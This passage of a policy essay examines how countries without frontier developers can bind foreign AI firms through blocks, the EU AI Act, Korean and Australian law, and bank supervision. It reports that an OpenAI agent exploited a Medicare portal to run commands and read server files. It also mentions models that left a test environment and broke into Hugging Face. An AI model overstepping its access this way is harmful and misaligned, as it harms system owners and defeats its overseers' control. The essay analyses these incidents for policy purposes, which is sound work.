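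Blocking Grok could still prevent some of this abuse, because users would again have to find a specialised tool and post the result elsewhere, steps that image editing on X had removed. Most of the 839 users in the study appeared only once, and people like them may be less willing to take those steps.

### Models that people have already downloaded

Blocking a developer's website does not disable copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Fontana and colleagues, for example, ran Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers in the Netherlands to sort the Grok conversations. If the Dutch government had then blocked all of the developer's websites, their copy would have kept working.

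Whether downloadable models undermine a block depends on what the government wanted to prevent. If it blocked DeepSeek's app to keep personal data out of China, a local company running downloaded DeepSeek weights may be no problem, because the data can stay on that company's computers. If it wanted to stop people from making sexual deepfakes, they can still make them with a downloaded image model. Other researchers cited by Fontana and colleagues found many such models on public websites. Since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, blocking hosted services alone would not keep a new ability out for long.

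### Blocking as a way to negotiate

A government that blocks a service to end its use has to maintain the block, watch for VPNs and deal with substitutes. If it wants the provider to negotiate, a block that some users get around may be enough, because it only has to make refusing worse for the provider than agreeing.

Suppose a provider earns $100,000 a month in a country, and a block cuts this by 70%, with the rest coming from customers who use VPNs. If the government would lift the block in return for turning off one feature there, at a cost of $20,000, the provider would recover that cost in about nine days. If more customers used VPNs and the block cost the provider only $30,000 a month, it would still recover the $20,000 within three weeks. But if the government demanded that the provider retrain its model at a cost of $5 million, a block costing $70,000 a month would have to last almost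 six years before the losses matched the cost of retraining.

This helps explain why governments won the changes they did. Geoblocking an image feature or adding an age declaration is fairly cheap, and the provider can often limit the change to one country. A small country is much less likely to get a different model this way unless countries with larger markets ask for the same thing. The calculation leaves out reputation, which may matter more to the provider than the lost income if a block attracts attention in those larger markets.

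The Philippines has since put similar pressure on other foreign platforms. Meta and Roblox agreed to age checks, parental controls and faster removal of harmful content, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta, Roblox agree to child-safety measures sought by Philippines* (2026). Later that month the cybercrime agency blocked the chat platform Discord, which had not offered the concrete commitments it wanted. Lamiel's *CICC blocks Discord, apologizes to affected users as agency awaits platform commitments* (2026) reports that the agency apologised to the people who lost access.

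Much of the harm from this kind of bargaining falls on users, who have little say in the terms. The legal limits can also be unclear. In August 2026 three large Philippine internet companies expanded their voluntary blocking of violent and harmful websites with the government's support. According to Newsbytes.PH's *Globe, PLDT-Smart, Converge widen blocking of violent, harmful content* (2026), some of the violent content had not necessarily been declared illegal, and questions remained about the legal basis and the safeguards.

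## Can a country bind an AI developer based abroad?

After people had already used Grok to hurt others, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked it to bargain over that one product. A law can set terms for every developer in advance. The European Union and South Korea have such laws, and Australia announced plans for one in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. All three can write rules for a company in California, but they cannot send officers into its offices to enforce them.

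### How market access becomes leverage

Governments usually bind foreign developers by regulating any company that serves local users, wherever it is based. A developer in San Francisco has to meet the EU's rules because it has customers in Paris, much as a foreign book dealer at the Frankfurt fair had to satisfy the emperor's commissioners.

The regulator then needs someone it can reach. Many laws require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, a person or firm inside the territory that keeps the company's documents and answers official questions. The representative does not necessarily have anything the regulator can seize. Elizabeth I's government required more of book importers, who had to pledge money as security for their obedience.

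If the company still disobeys, the regulator can fine it and eventually exclude it from the market. But a company with no property in the country can refuse to pay and leave, so a fine can never cost it more than the market is worth. Suppose that *F* is the fine, *V* is the future profit the company expects to make in the country, *A* is the property there that officials could seize, and *p* is the chance that they catch and punish a violation. Then:

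expected cost of disobeying = *p* × min(*F*, *V* + *A*)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The company has a financial reason to obey only if obeying costs less than this.

A small country gains little by copying the EU's fines, which can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. A developer that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU would probably pay the maximum fine, which equals about eight weeks of its EU revenue. If the developer earns only 1% of its revenue in the small country, the same fine equals three years of revenue there, and the developer might well leave instead.

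### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give necessary information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training material. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

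Article 55 places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks they find; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the Act's requirements, and providers that don't sign it must comply in another way.

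Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties and do not need a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. All the duties are therefore likely to apply to developers of the strongest open-weight models.

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after those rules began to apply. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Office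 can also fine a company for refusing a request for information.

National authorities supervise much of the rest of the Act, and many started late. By March 2026, only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, though the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

In 2026 the EU also delayed part of the Act through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendment also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit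 content. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendment was still under negotiation, explains that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### What has the EU enforced so far?

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). He says the Office had been very cooperative until then, but the letters showed that it now expected providers to have worked out whether their models carried systemic risk, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received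 requests but dates them to 1 September, so there may have been more than one batch.

The Commission's public language became tougher that month. Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. About a month earlier, an official had told Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

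One of those incidents had become public just before the Office gained its powers. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also has outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.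 A small staff may be enough. Nagasaki's book inspectorate had only three people in 1664, and the EU likewise has few developers to watch, although testing a frontier model is much harder than checking a book for Christian content.

The best-documented enforcement of the model rules by December 2026 is therefore a set of letters. Providers have good reason to answer them, since they can be fined for not replying, and the Office can later compare their answers with what they do. But answering a letter is a very small burden for a large developer, so a reply is weak evidence of what would happen if the Commission ordered one to change or withdraw its main product.

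### South Korea's smaller penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it covers foreign companies whose AI affects users in the country. Those without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if their revenue or number of Korean users is large enough. Developers may also have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

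The main difference is the penalty. The largest fine under the Korean act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. A foreign developer that obeys the Korean act probably does so for good relations with Korean officials and customers, not for fear of the fine.

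The representative may still be useful, because officials have someone in Korea to question when something goes wrong. Korea can also use other laws. It suspended DeepSeek's app over data protection, which kept the company from gaining new users there and presumably mattered more to it than $20,000.

Most other countries have even less binding law for developers. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Several had set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these could act on what they found. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers, but these duties are not yet law, and both countries have less market power than the EU.

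### Do EU rules protect people elsewhere?

A country that cannot bind a developer might still benefit from the Brussels effect if the EU binds that developer. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of whether this effect will happen with AI.

Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance can be divided by country in a way that data protection compliance could not. To obey the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored personal data and recorded consent, after which they saved nothing by running a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, the trained model can stay the same in every country while the paperwork around it changes. A provider can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap because the expensive work of building the model is already done.

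Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will tend to follow it everywhere. The Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules could eventually require changes to the model if the EU specifies them early enough. The answer depends on which duty is at issue:

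| Duty | Can the provider limit it to the EU? | What other countries gain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and risk reports | Yes, easily | Little, unless they obtain copies |
| Testing before release | It can keep the results private | A safer model, if the provider fixes what it finds |
| Filters around a hosted model | Yes, by checking where users are | Nothing, unless the provider extends them |
| Safety training built into the weights | Only by making a second version | The same protection, unless someone removes it from a downloaded copy |

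A company can apply some safeguards to all its users and others only in certain jurisdictions. X applied one of its restrictions on Grok to every user and another only where the images were illegal.

A company that follows the Code everywhere may be doing so for other reasons. Developers test their models partly to protect their reputations, and California's Senate Bill 53 puts duties on some of the same companies. To show a Brussels effect, a researcher would need to find a safeguard that a company added because of the EU and also used in countries that did not require it.

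Divisible compliance helps smaller countries because once a developer has written a risk report for the EU, sending a copy to Canberra or Nairobi costs very little. Under the formula above, even a small market is then worth complying for. A non-host country is therefore more likely to succeed if it asks for existing documents and tests than if it designs its own.

### Would the United States let anyone enforce these rules?

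The formula leaves out the developer's home government, which could punish a country for enforcing its rules. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that this threat makes serious enforcement unrealistic, though he has few complaints about the technical quality of the EU's model rules and calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool.

In Leicht's account, a frontier developer that finds a demand too annoying will quickly ask the US administration for help. The administration wants full control over AI development at home and can win votes by defending American companies. He thinks European governments will choose not to fight over this issue, because they have other disputes with Washington and fear retaliation. He doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more welcoming.

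He also argues that the conditions that helped earlier EU rules no longer exist. Regulation of foreign companies works best when mid-level officials negotiate it quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice. He suggests that this may explain why the EU's data protection law succeeded. Each later attempt has met opposition sooner, and AI is now far too prominent for officials to settle its rules out of public view.

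Leicht sees drawbacks to such rules even when they do not provoke retaliation. A country that regulates frontier AI uses its limited influence over the United States on a benefit for the whole world. Such regulation also lets American opponents of AI safety describe it as a European import. He would rather these countries worked on how AI is used and on defences against misuse.

Schwab and colleagues offer a partial reply. They agree that these states, acting individually, cannot write treaties that bind the frontier developers, but think the states can build systems for testing and reporting, and fill gaps in their own laws, without waiting for an international agreement. They also consider the sceptical case hard to answer from published evidence, because earlier surveys recorded which laws existed but not what duties they imposed. Their own survey lists those duties, but it cannot show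 whether a government would enforce them against the wishes of the US government.

A foreign request for information is much harder to present as an attack on American sovereignty if American law already requires the developer to disclose something similar. Leicht questions how much transparency the EU gained beyond what California's Senate Bill 53 already provided, and concludes that the effort was hardly worthwhile, but this overlap also makes the EU's request easier to defend. The match isn't exact, since California's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in EU rules. A company might have to write two reports about one event, but this is a small burden.

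Leicht is probably right about the most ambitious demands, such as an order to retrain or recall a leading American model. The EU has so far mainly asked for information, so its conduct cannot test this. His argument is weaker where a country wants to know about harm to its own people. Australia had such an incident in June 2026.

### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. This agent was for internal use and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance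 scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server by sending them through the public reporting page, which it could do without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or passwords, deleted anything, or set up a way to regain access.

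The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

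About 92 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident, at least 29 more passed before the email, and the Australian government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. A law requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them would have removed most of the 29-day delay. It would not have shortened the first 54 days unless it also made companies monitor their agents more closely, and the Australian government was responsible for the last nine.

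OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and its slow response. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new measures against rogue agents, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

### What Australia recommended and what it announced

The government also commissioned a review from the prime minister's department (PM&C). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also faulted Australian officials, who had designed their incident procedures for malicious attacks and did not quickly recognise that this was something new.

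Many of the review's 18 recommendations are cautious. The first is to exchange more information and staff with frontier developers. The third is only to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review also suggested a new criminal offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model caused. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but the one on the offence was only to consider it, so accepting it did not create the offence.

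On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further than the review on reporting, announcing a law that would set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, with a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that companies would have to assess risks and keep disclosing how they manage safety.

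None of this was law in early December 2026. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had not set a date for introducing a bill, though Information Age expects legislation in 2027. The size of the penalties is also unknown.

| | European Union | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force; model rules enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Announced, with no bill yet |
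| Foreign companies covered | Providers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Companies whose AI affects Korean users | Frontier companies operating in Australia |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won | Not announced |
| Enforcement | Requests for information | Grace period on fines | None possible yet |

Finding qualified people to test models and investigate incidents may be as difficult as passing the law. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them.

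### What could Australia enforce against a foreign developer?

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the June breach had broken any Australian law. Computer crimes usually require that someone meant to gain access, and the agent's developers may not have known what it was doing. An offence of failing to prevent harm would avoid this problem, because prosecutors would only have to prove that the company had not taken reasonable precautions.

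A country that fines a foreign AI developer would still have to collect the money. An Australian court can order an American company to pay a fine, but American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines. Australia would have to rely on the company's assets in Australia, such as a local subsidiary, an office or money owed by Australian customers.

Suppose a developer expects future profits of $300 million from Australia and has $20 million of property there. Even if the law allowed a fine of $1 billion, the developer could leave and lose at most $320 million. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of punishment, disobeying has an expected cost of $32 million, so it would spend $5 million on incident reports and outside tests. If Australia demanded changes that cost $100 million, obeying would be cheaper only if the chance of punishment exceeded about 31%.

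This seems to be the reasoning behind the review's second recommendation, which is to encourage frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage". More local property and staff would raise *A* in the formula, and a company with a large Australian office would find it harder to leave. But the company could also gain leverage over the government, which hopes that its new standards will attract investment and may be reluctant to punish a company that has just opened a laboratory and could close it.

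Kwon's appearance suggests that Australia can obtain some cooperation from a foreign developer without a fine. A parliamentary committee in Canberra cannot compel an executive who stays in the United States to give evidence. OpenAI presumably sent him because it wanted to keep the trust of its Australian customers, including the government. A reporting duty would build on the same motive and would also make failing to report an offence.

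Even a well-enforced law on market access would not deter everyone abroad who could do harm. Nobody in Australia had bought or used the agent that broke into the portal. Australia can still make OpenAI take responsibility for such agents as a condition of doing business there, because OpenAI has Australian customers to lose. But a developer with no Australian customers could do the same damage without fearing exclusion, and so could someone abroad running a downloaded model.

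## What can a country require of those who deploy AI on its soil?

Deployers such as banks and hospitals have staff, property and customers in the country they serve, so its government can penalise them even if it has no power over a developer in California or Beijing. It can, for example, revoke a local bank's licence. Catholic authorities could not reach the printers of foreign books, so they relied on a similar kind of control, expurgating the books and licensing their readers.

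### The case for regulating deployers

Hacker and colleagues expect many firms, including small and medium-sized ones, to adapt frontier models for particular customers, because adapting a model costs much less than training one.

A state doesn't need another government's help to punish firms that deploy AI on its soil, and no small group of very large firms will dominate the market and press for lenient enforcement. Firms that pay to comply will want their rivals to pay too, so they have a reason to sue or report those that cheat. Regulators should also find it easier to hire experts when they aren't bidding against a few very rich companies.

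The French book trade partly supports the point about rivals. Inspectors were strict about piracy in Paris, where it cost them money, and lenient in Lyon, where their colleagues profited from it. Competitors enforce a rule only when they lose from others breaking it. If every bank in a country saves money by skipping the same test, no bank gains by complaining.

The argument also depends on deployment markets staying competitive. Hacker and colleagues expect this but offer no market data to support it. They advise states to make avoiding market concentration their first priority.

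In finance, many deployers of AI can depend on very few suppliers. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models how an attack on one AI vendor could spread through the banking system, and concludes that supervisors would need each bank to report on the vendors it relies on. Most banks now build and check their own credit models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a possible future in which many lenders instead share a few general-purpose prediction systems. Shared testing and documentation would save these lenders work, but they could also all make the same mistakes.

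Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse one in ten sound applicants. If their errors are independent, a sound applicant who tries all three has a one in a thousand chance of being refused by all of them. If all three rely on one model and so make the same errors about the same people, the chance is one in ten, and competition between the banks would not help these applicants.

Concentration among deployers may be less of a problem than Hacker and colleagues fear. Many countries have only a few large banks, yet their supervisors control them closely because a bank cannot operate without a licence. Nearly everything a local bank owns or expects to earn is inside the country, so it can't escape a fine by leaving. A licence therefore seems a better basis for enforcement than a market with many deployers, although many deployers, such as recruitment agencies and online shops, may not need a licence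 to operate.

### What have twenty jurisdictions written down?

Schwab and colleagues found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions. Of these provisions, 85 (22%) were in binding law, including 26 from the EU and 18 from Brazil. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

The researchers looked for four kinds of rules: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models, prohibitions and the monitoring that goes with them, and duties to report serious incidents. They normally made one record for each relevant section of a document, noting who had the duty and the consequences of ignoring it. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that too. An AI model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

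| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions on a use of AI | 90 |
| Prohibitions on a capability | 24 |
| Prohibitions on a harmful outcome | 13 |
| AI-specific public bodies with enforcement powers | 4 of 31 |
| Jurisdictions with no duty to report serious incidents | 8 of 20 |
| Reporting provisions with both a deadline and a penalty | 3 of 27 |

A ban on use might forbid a political campaign from publishing a faked video of its opponent, while a ban on capability might forbid a model that can copy itself to other computers. Non-host countries have good reason to prefer bans on use, because they can punish the local campaign but may never get to test the model before its release. About half of the use bans were in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. But officials can enforce a use ban only after someone breaks it, and 56% of all the bans do not mention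 how to detect a breach.

Four of the 144 public bodies in the study are AI-specific and have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Ministries and older regulators do most of the work of governing AI, so the small number of specialised enforcers matters less than it may seem. Almost four in five of the 144 bodies existed before governments gave them any role in AI, and nearly half of the 144 can enforce rules.

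The eight jurisdictions without a reporting duty are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UAE. France and Germany also have none in their domestic law, but the EU's duties apply there.

The 22% figure understates how much binding law deployers already face, because Schwab and colleagues included only rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks. A law that requires fair lending binds a bank whether it uses AI, a spreadsheet or a clerk, but it is not among the 382 provisions. Counting provisions also gives a long guideline with many sections more weight than a short, strict law.

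The sample was not random, and the categories come partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. The study records what the rules require, not whether anyone obeys them. It is also inconsistent about Korea. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings list an article of Korea's AI act as such a requirement.

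### Why a bank supervisor's guidance can bind

None of the five financial documents in the study is a statute, but Schwab and colleagues class 15 of the documents' 21 provisions as enforceable. They attribute this to the supervisor's relationship with the firms it licenses. The supervisor already inspects these firms and can ask at its next visit why one of them ignored the guidance.

Under the study's coding rules, a recommendation counts as enforceable if the body that issued it has enforcement powers. Guidance from a bank supervisor will usually qualify, so the figure is not independent evidence that banks comply.

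The UAE provides better evidence. In February 2026, its central bank issued guidance on AI for all the financial institutions it licenses. Hadef Partners (2026), a law firm, says the guidance is not legally binding but is a clear sign of what supervisors will expect. An expert who reviewed the study's findings said the guidance works like binding law, because a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

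The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued similar guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and all types of AI, and take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will answer for AI in their services even if another company developed or runs it, so a Singaporean bank will not be able to excuse a bad decision by blaming a foreign developer. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

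Guidance can also work outside finance. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had recommended more openness about AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

### How Japan regulates by buying

According to the study, Japan had no binding law on general-purpose AI, but its government can refuse to buy a system. Under a 2026 guideline, companies that sell generative AI to the government must meet the testing requirements in its check sheets. Officials verify the system before release and again after a major model update. The repeat check is especially useful for a hosted model, which a developer abroad may update without asking the buyer.

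Schwab and colleagues' Japanese interviewee said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The example was a set of security guidelines for telecommunications suppliers that never named their target, though everyone understood who was meant. This is one person's account, and another country could not acquire the same habit of obedience by copying the guidelines.

Buying power does not depend entirely on that habit, since a supplier that wants the contract must accept its terms in any country. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its government agencies to use an assessment that covers, among other things, whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting. But such rules cover only what the government buys, and a foreign developer may give up a small contract rather than answer difficult questions about its model.

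### A bank that uses a foreign model for loans

Suppose a bank in a non-host country uses a hosted American model to help decide on small-business loans. The model reads each application, summarises the applicant's accounts and recommends approval or refusal. The country's bank supervisor has no authority over the developer, but it can set conditions that the bank must meet before using the system on real applications.

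The bank can test the model by running it on old applications and comparing its recommendations with what happened to the loans. It can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the applicant's name. Suppose the recommendation changes in 40 of 1,000 pairs. The bank should then submit each of the 1,000 applications twice, unchanged, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If 35 recommendations change in this second test, the names probably made little difference.

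The supervisor should also care who does the testing. Banks already check their credit models through "effective challenge", which *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes as independent criticism from reviewers who understand the model and have enough authority to get its use changed. The paper also warns of a common mistake in judging AI tools that do this checking. A bank that compares the tool only with manual work attributes to the AI improvements that came from digital records and ordinary automated tests. A lender could make the same mistake by comparing a foreign model with its loan officers but not with a simple scoring formula.

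Tests can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one application in 500, a test of 1,000 applications has a 14% chance of including no affected cases. The bank therefore has to keep checking after the system goes live.

For each application, the bank can log what it sent to the model, the model's output and the model version. The version matters because hosted products change quickly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI models that choose between set options, found that within three weeks one vendor's documentation went from listing only text input to listing experimental image input and a new model version. A bank that had copied the old description without a date would have had a false statement in its files.

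The audit labels each claim about a model by its source: the vendor's documentation, the program code, the auditor's own measurements, or "not published". A supervisor could ask a bank to use the same labels in its records to see how much the bank was accepting without checking.

The supervisor can require a loan officer to make the final decision on a loan. Hadef Partners think that fully automated credit decisions are unlikely to satisfy the UAE guidance. *CredWise* (2026) describes a prototype that gives a human reviewer the predicted risk, the reasons for it and the relevant lending policy as separate pieces of evidence, so that the language model does not decide.

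A requirement that a human make the decision is easy to satisfy on paper. An officer who must approve 200 applications in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The supervisor can ask how often officers overrule the model and have the bank include applications with known mistakes to see whether anyone notices.

**Incident reports** are harder, because someone has to define an incident. Korea's financial guidelines ask firms to report immediately when an AI incident threatens or may threaten the wider financial system. The guidelines are voluntary and use an existing reporting channel. Schwab and colleagues warn that such a channel may miss AI failures that cause no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment. A model that wrongly refused hundreds of bakers and taxi drivers would cause none of these, so the supervisor would have to list unfair or unexplained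 refusals as a reason to report.

It would also need to compare reports from different banks. Three odd refusals at one bank may look like chance, but the same pattern at six banks that use the same model would suggest a common cause. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in any of the twenty jurisdictions requiring anyone to combine reports across developers and models.

**Contract terms** let the supervisor influence the developer indirectly. The supervisor can forbid a bank to use a model unless the contract gives the bank notice of updates, prompt warning of security problems, and rights to information and audit. According to Hadef Partners, the UAE guidance calls for audit and information rights and a yearly outside cybersecurity review of AI suppliers.

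The contract must cover customer data too. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) asks whether sending card details or identity numbers to a hosted model takes them outside the area a bank is responsible for protecting. The bank should settle this with the developer before it sends any data abroad.

A large developer may refuse to rewrite its standard contract for one bank. It has more reason to agree if the supervisor sets the same terms for every bank in the country, but a small country's market may still not justify the effort. If the developer refuses, the bank can use another model or do without one.

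| Subject | What the bank can supply | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Results on its own applications | Details of the training data and results of unpublished tests |
| Logs | Requests, answers and version names | A full account of what changed between versions |
| Human review | Who decided, and how often they overruled the model | Nothing |
| Incidents | Harm to the bank's customers | Whether other customers reported the same fault |
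| Contract terms | Its own safeguards, and a decision to stop using the model | Proof of how it handles the bank's data |
| Repairs | New instructions, filters or a different model | Retraining of the original model |

If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the version would not change without its knowledge and the data could stay in the country. But the bank would still depend on the developer to explain how the model was trained.

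### What rules for deployers miss

A bank that deploys AI has reason to follow domestic rules because it wants to keep its licence. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls that governments can apply to AI after training, concludes that such rules bind cooperative deployers inside a country. They do not bind a foreign provider that does not sell there, or a foreign state that runs a model on its own computers.

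Someone in the country who runs a downloaded model at home has no licence to lose and no duty to keep logs. The police can prosecute if that person uses the model for fraud, but usually only after a victim complains. An attacker abroad is even harder to punish. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had no Australian deployer, so rules for Australian banks and hospitals would not have applied to it.

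Training also builds some faults into a model before any deployer sees it. If a model tends to invent facts about small companies, each bank that uses it has to discover this and work around it separately. Like the Church's revisers, who had to correct a book copy by copy, deployers cannot remove the cause. A bank can at least use one filter to check every answer it receives.

Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot deal with every risk. They want deployer states to cooperate on technical standards for developers, partly because standards bodies usually give each country one vote. That vote matters more if a large market then writes the standard into law, as the EU's AI Act allows. But Schwab and colleagues found that no official European standard for general-purpose models existed by mid-2026.

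### Defences that need no authority over the developer

A country can also make attacks less likely to succeed, whoever built the attacker's model, by getting organisations to install security patches quickly. Once a patch is published, attackers can use it to work out the weakness it fixes, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

Suppose attackers used to need ten days to turn a software repair into a working attack, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the repair. The hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29. If the hospital then cuts its installation time to three days, it is exposed for only two, and is safer than before the attackers had AI. The health ministry can order faster installation in public hospitals and pay for the staff and spare equipment this requires. Faster installation will not help against weaknesses that attackers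 find before the software company does.

Governments can also use existing security rules for this. India's cyber emergency agency lists AI-assisted attacks among the events organisations must report within six hours. Britain's central bank, financial regulator and treasury issued a joint statement in May 2026 on frontier AI and the resilience of financial firms.

Fraud controls likewise work even when no one knows which model a criminal used. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* describes a typical payment-checking system, which collects data about the payment and the device, verifies the customer's identity, checks sanctions lists, scores the risk, and then approves, refuses or holds the payment. A cloned voice may fool an employee on the telephone, but the bank can still hold a large transfer to a new account until someone calls the customer back on a known number. Israel's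 anti-money-laundering authority has told firms to report suspicions involving deepfakes or other generative AI through the channel they already use for suspicious payments.

These controls also inconvenience honest people. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. A check that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly stops 1% of honest transfers would stop 90 frauds and delay 999 honest payments, about eleven for every fraud. The bank could check only large transfers to new accounts, which would delay fewer people but let more small frauds through. The banking supervisor can decide how much delay is acceptable without asking a foreign developer for anything.

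## Can a country reduce its dependence on foreign AI?

A bank supervisor can set conditions for using a foreign model only while the model is available. Importers of books seldom had to worry about losing access. Printers in Geneva and Amsterdam wanted to sell as many copies as they could, and a book that had reached Paris stayed there whatever its publisher later decided. But the provider of a hosted AI service can withdraw it from all users at once, and the provider's government can order the provider to do so.

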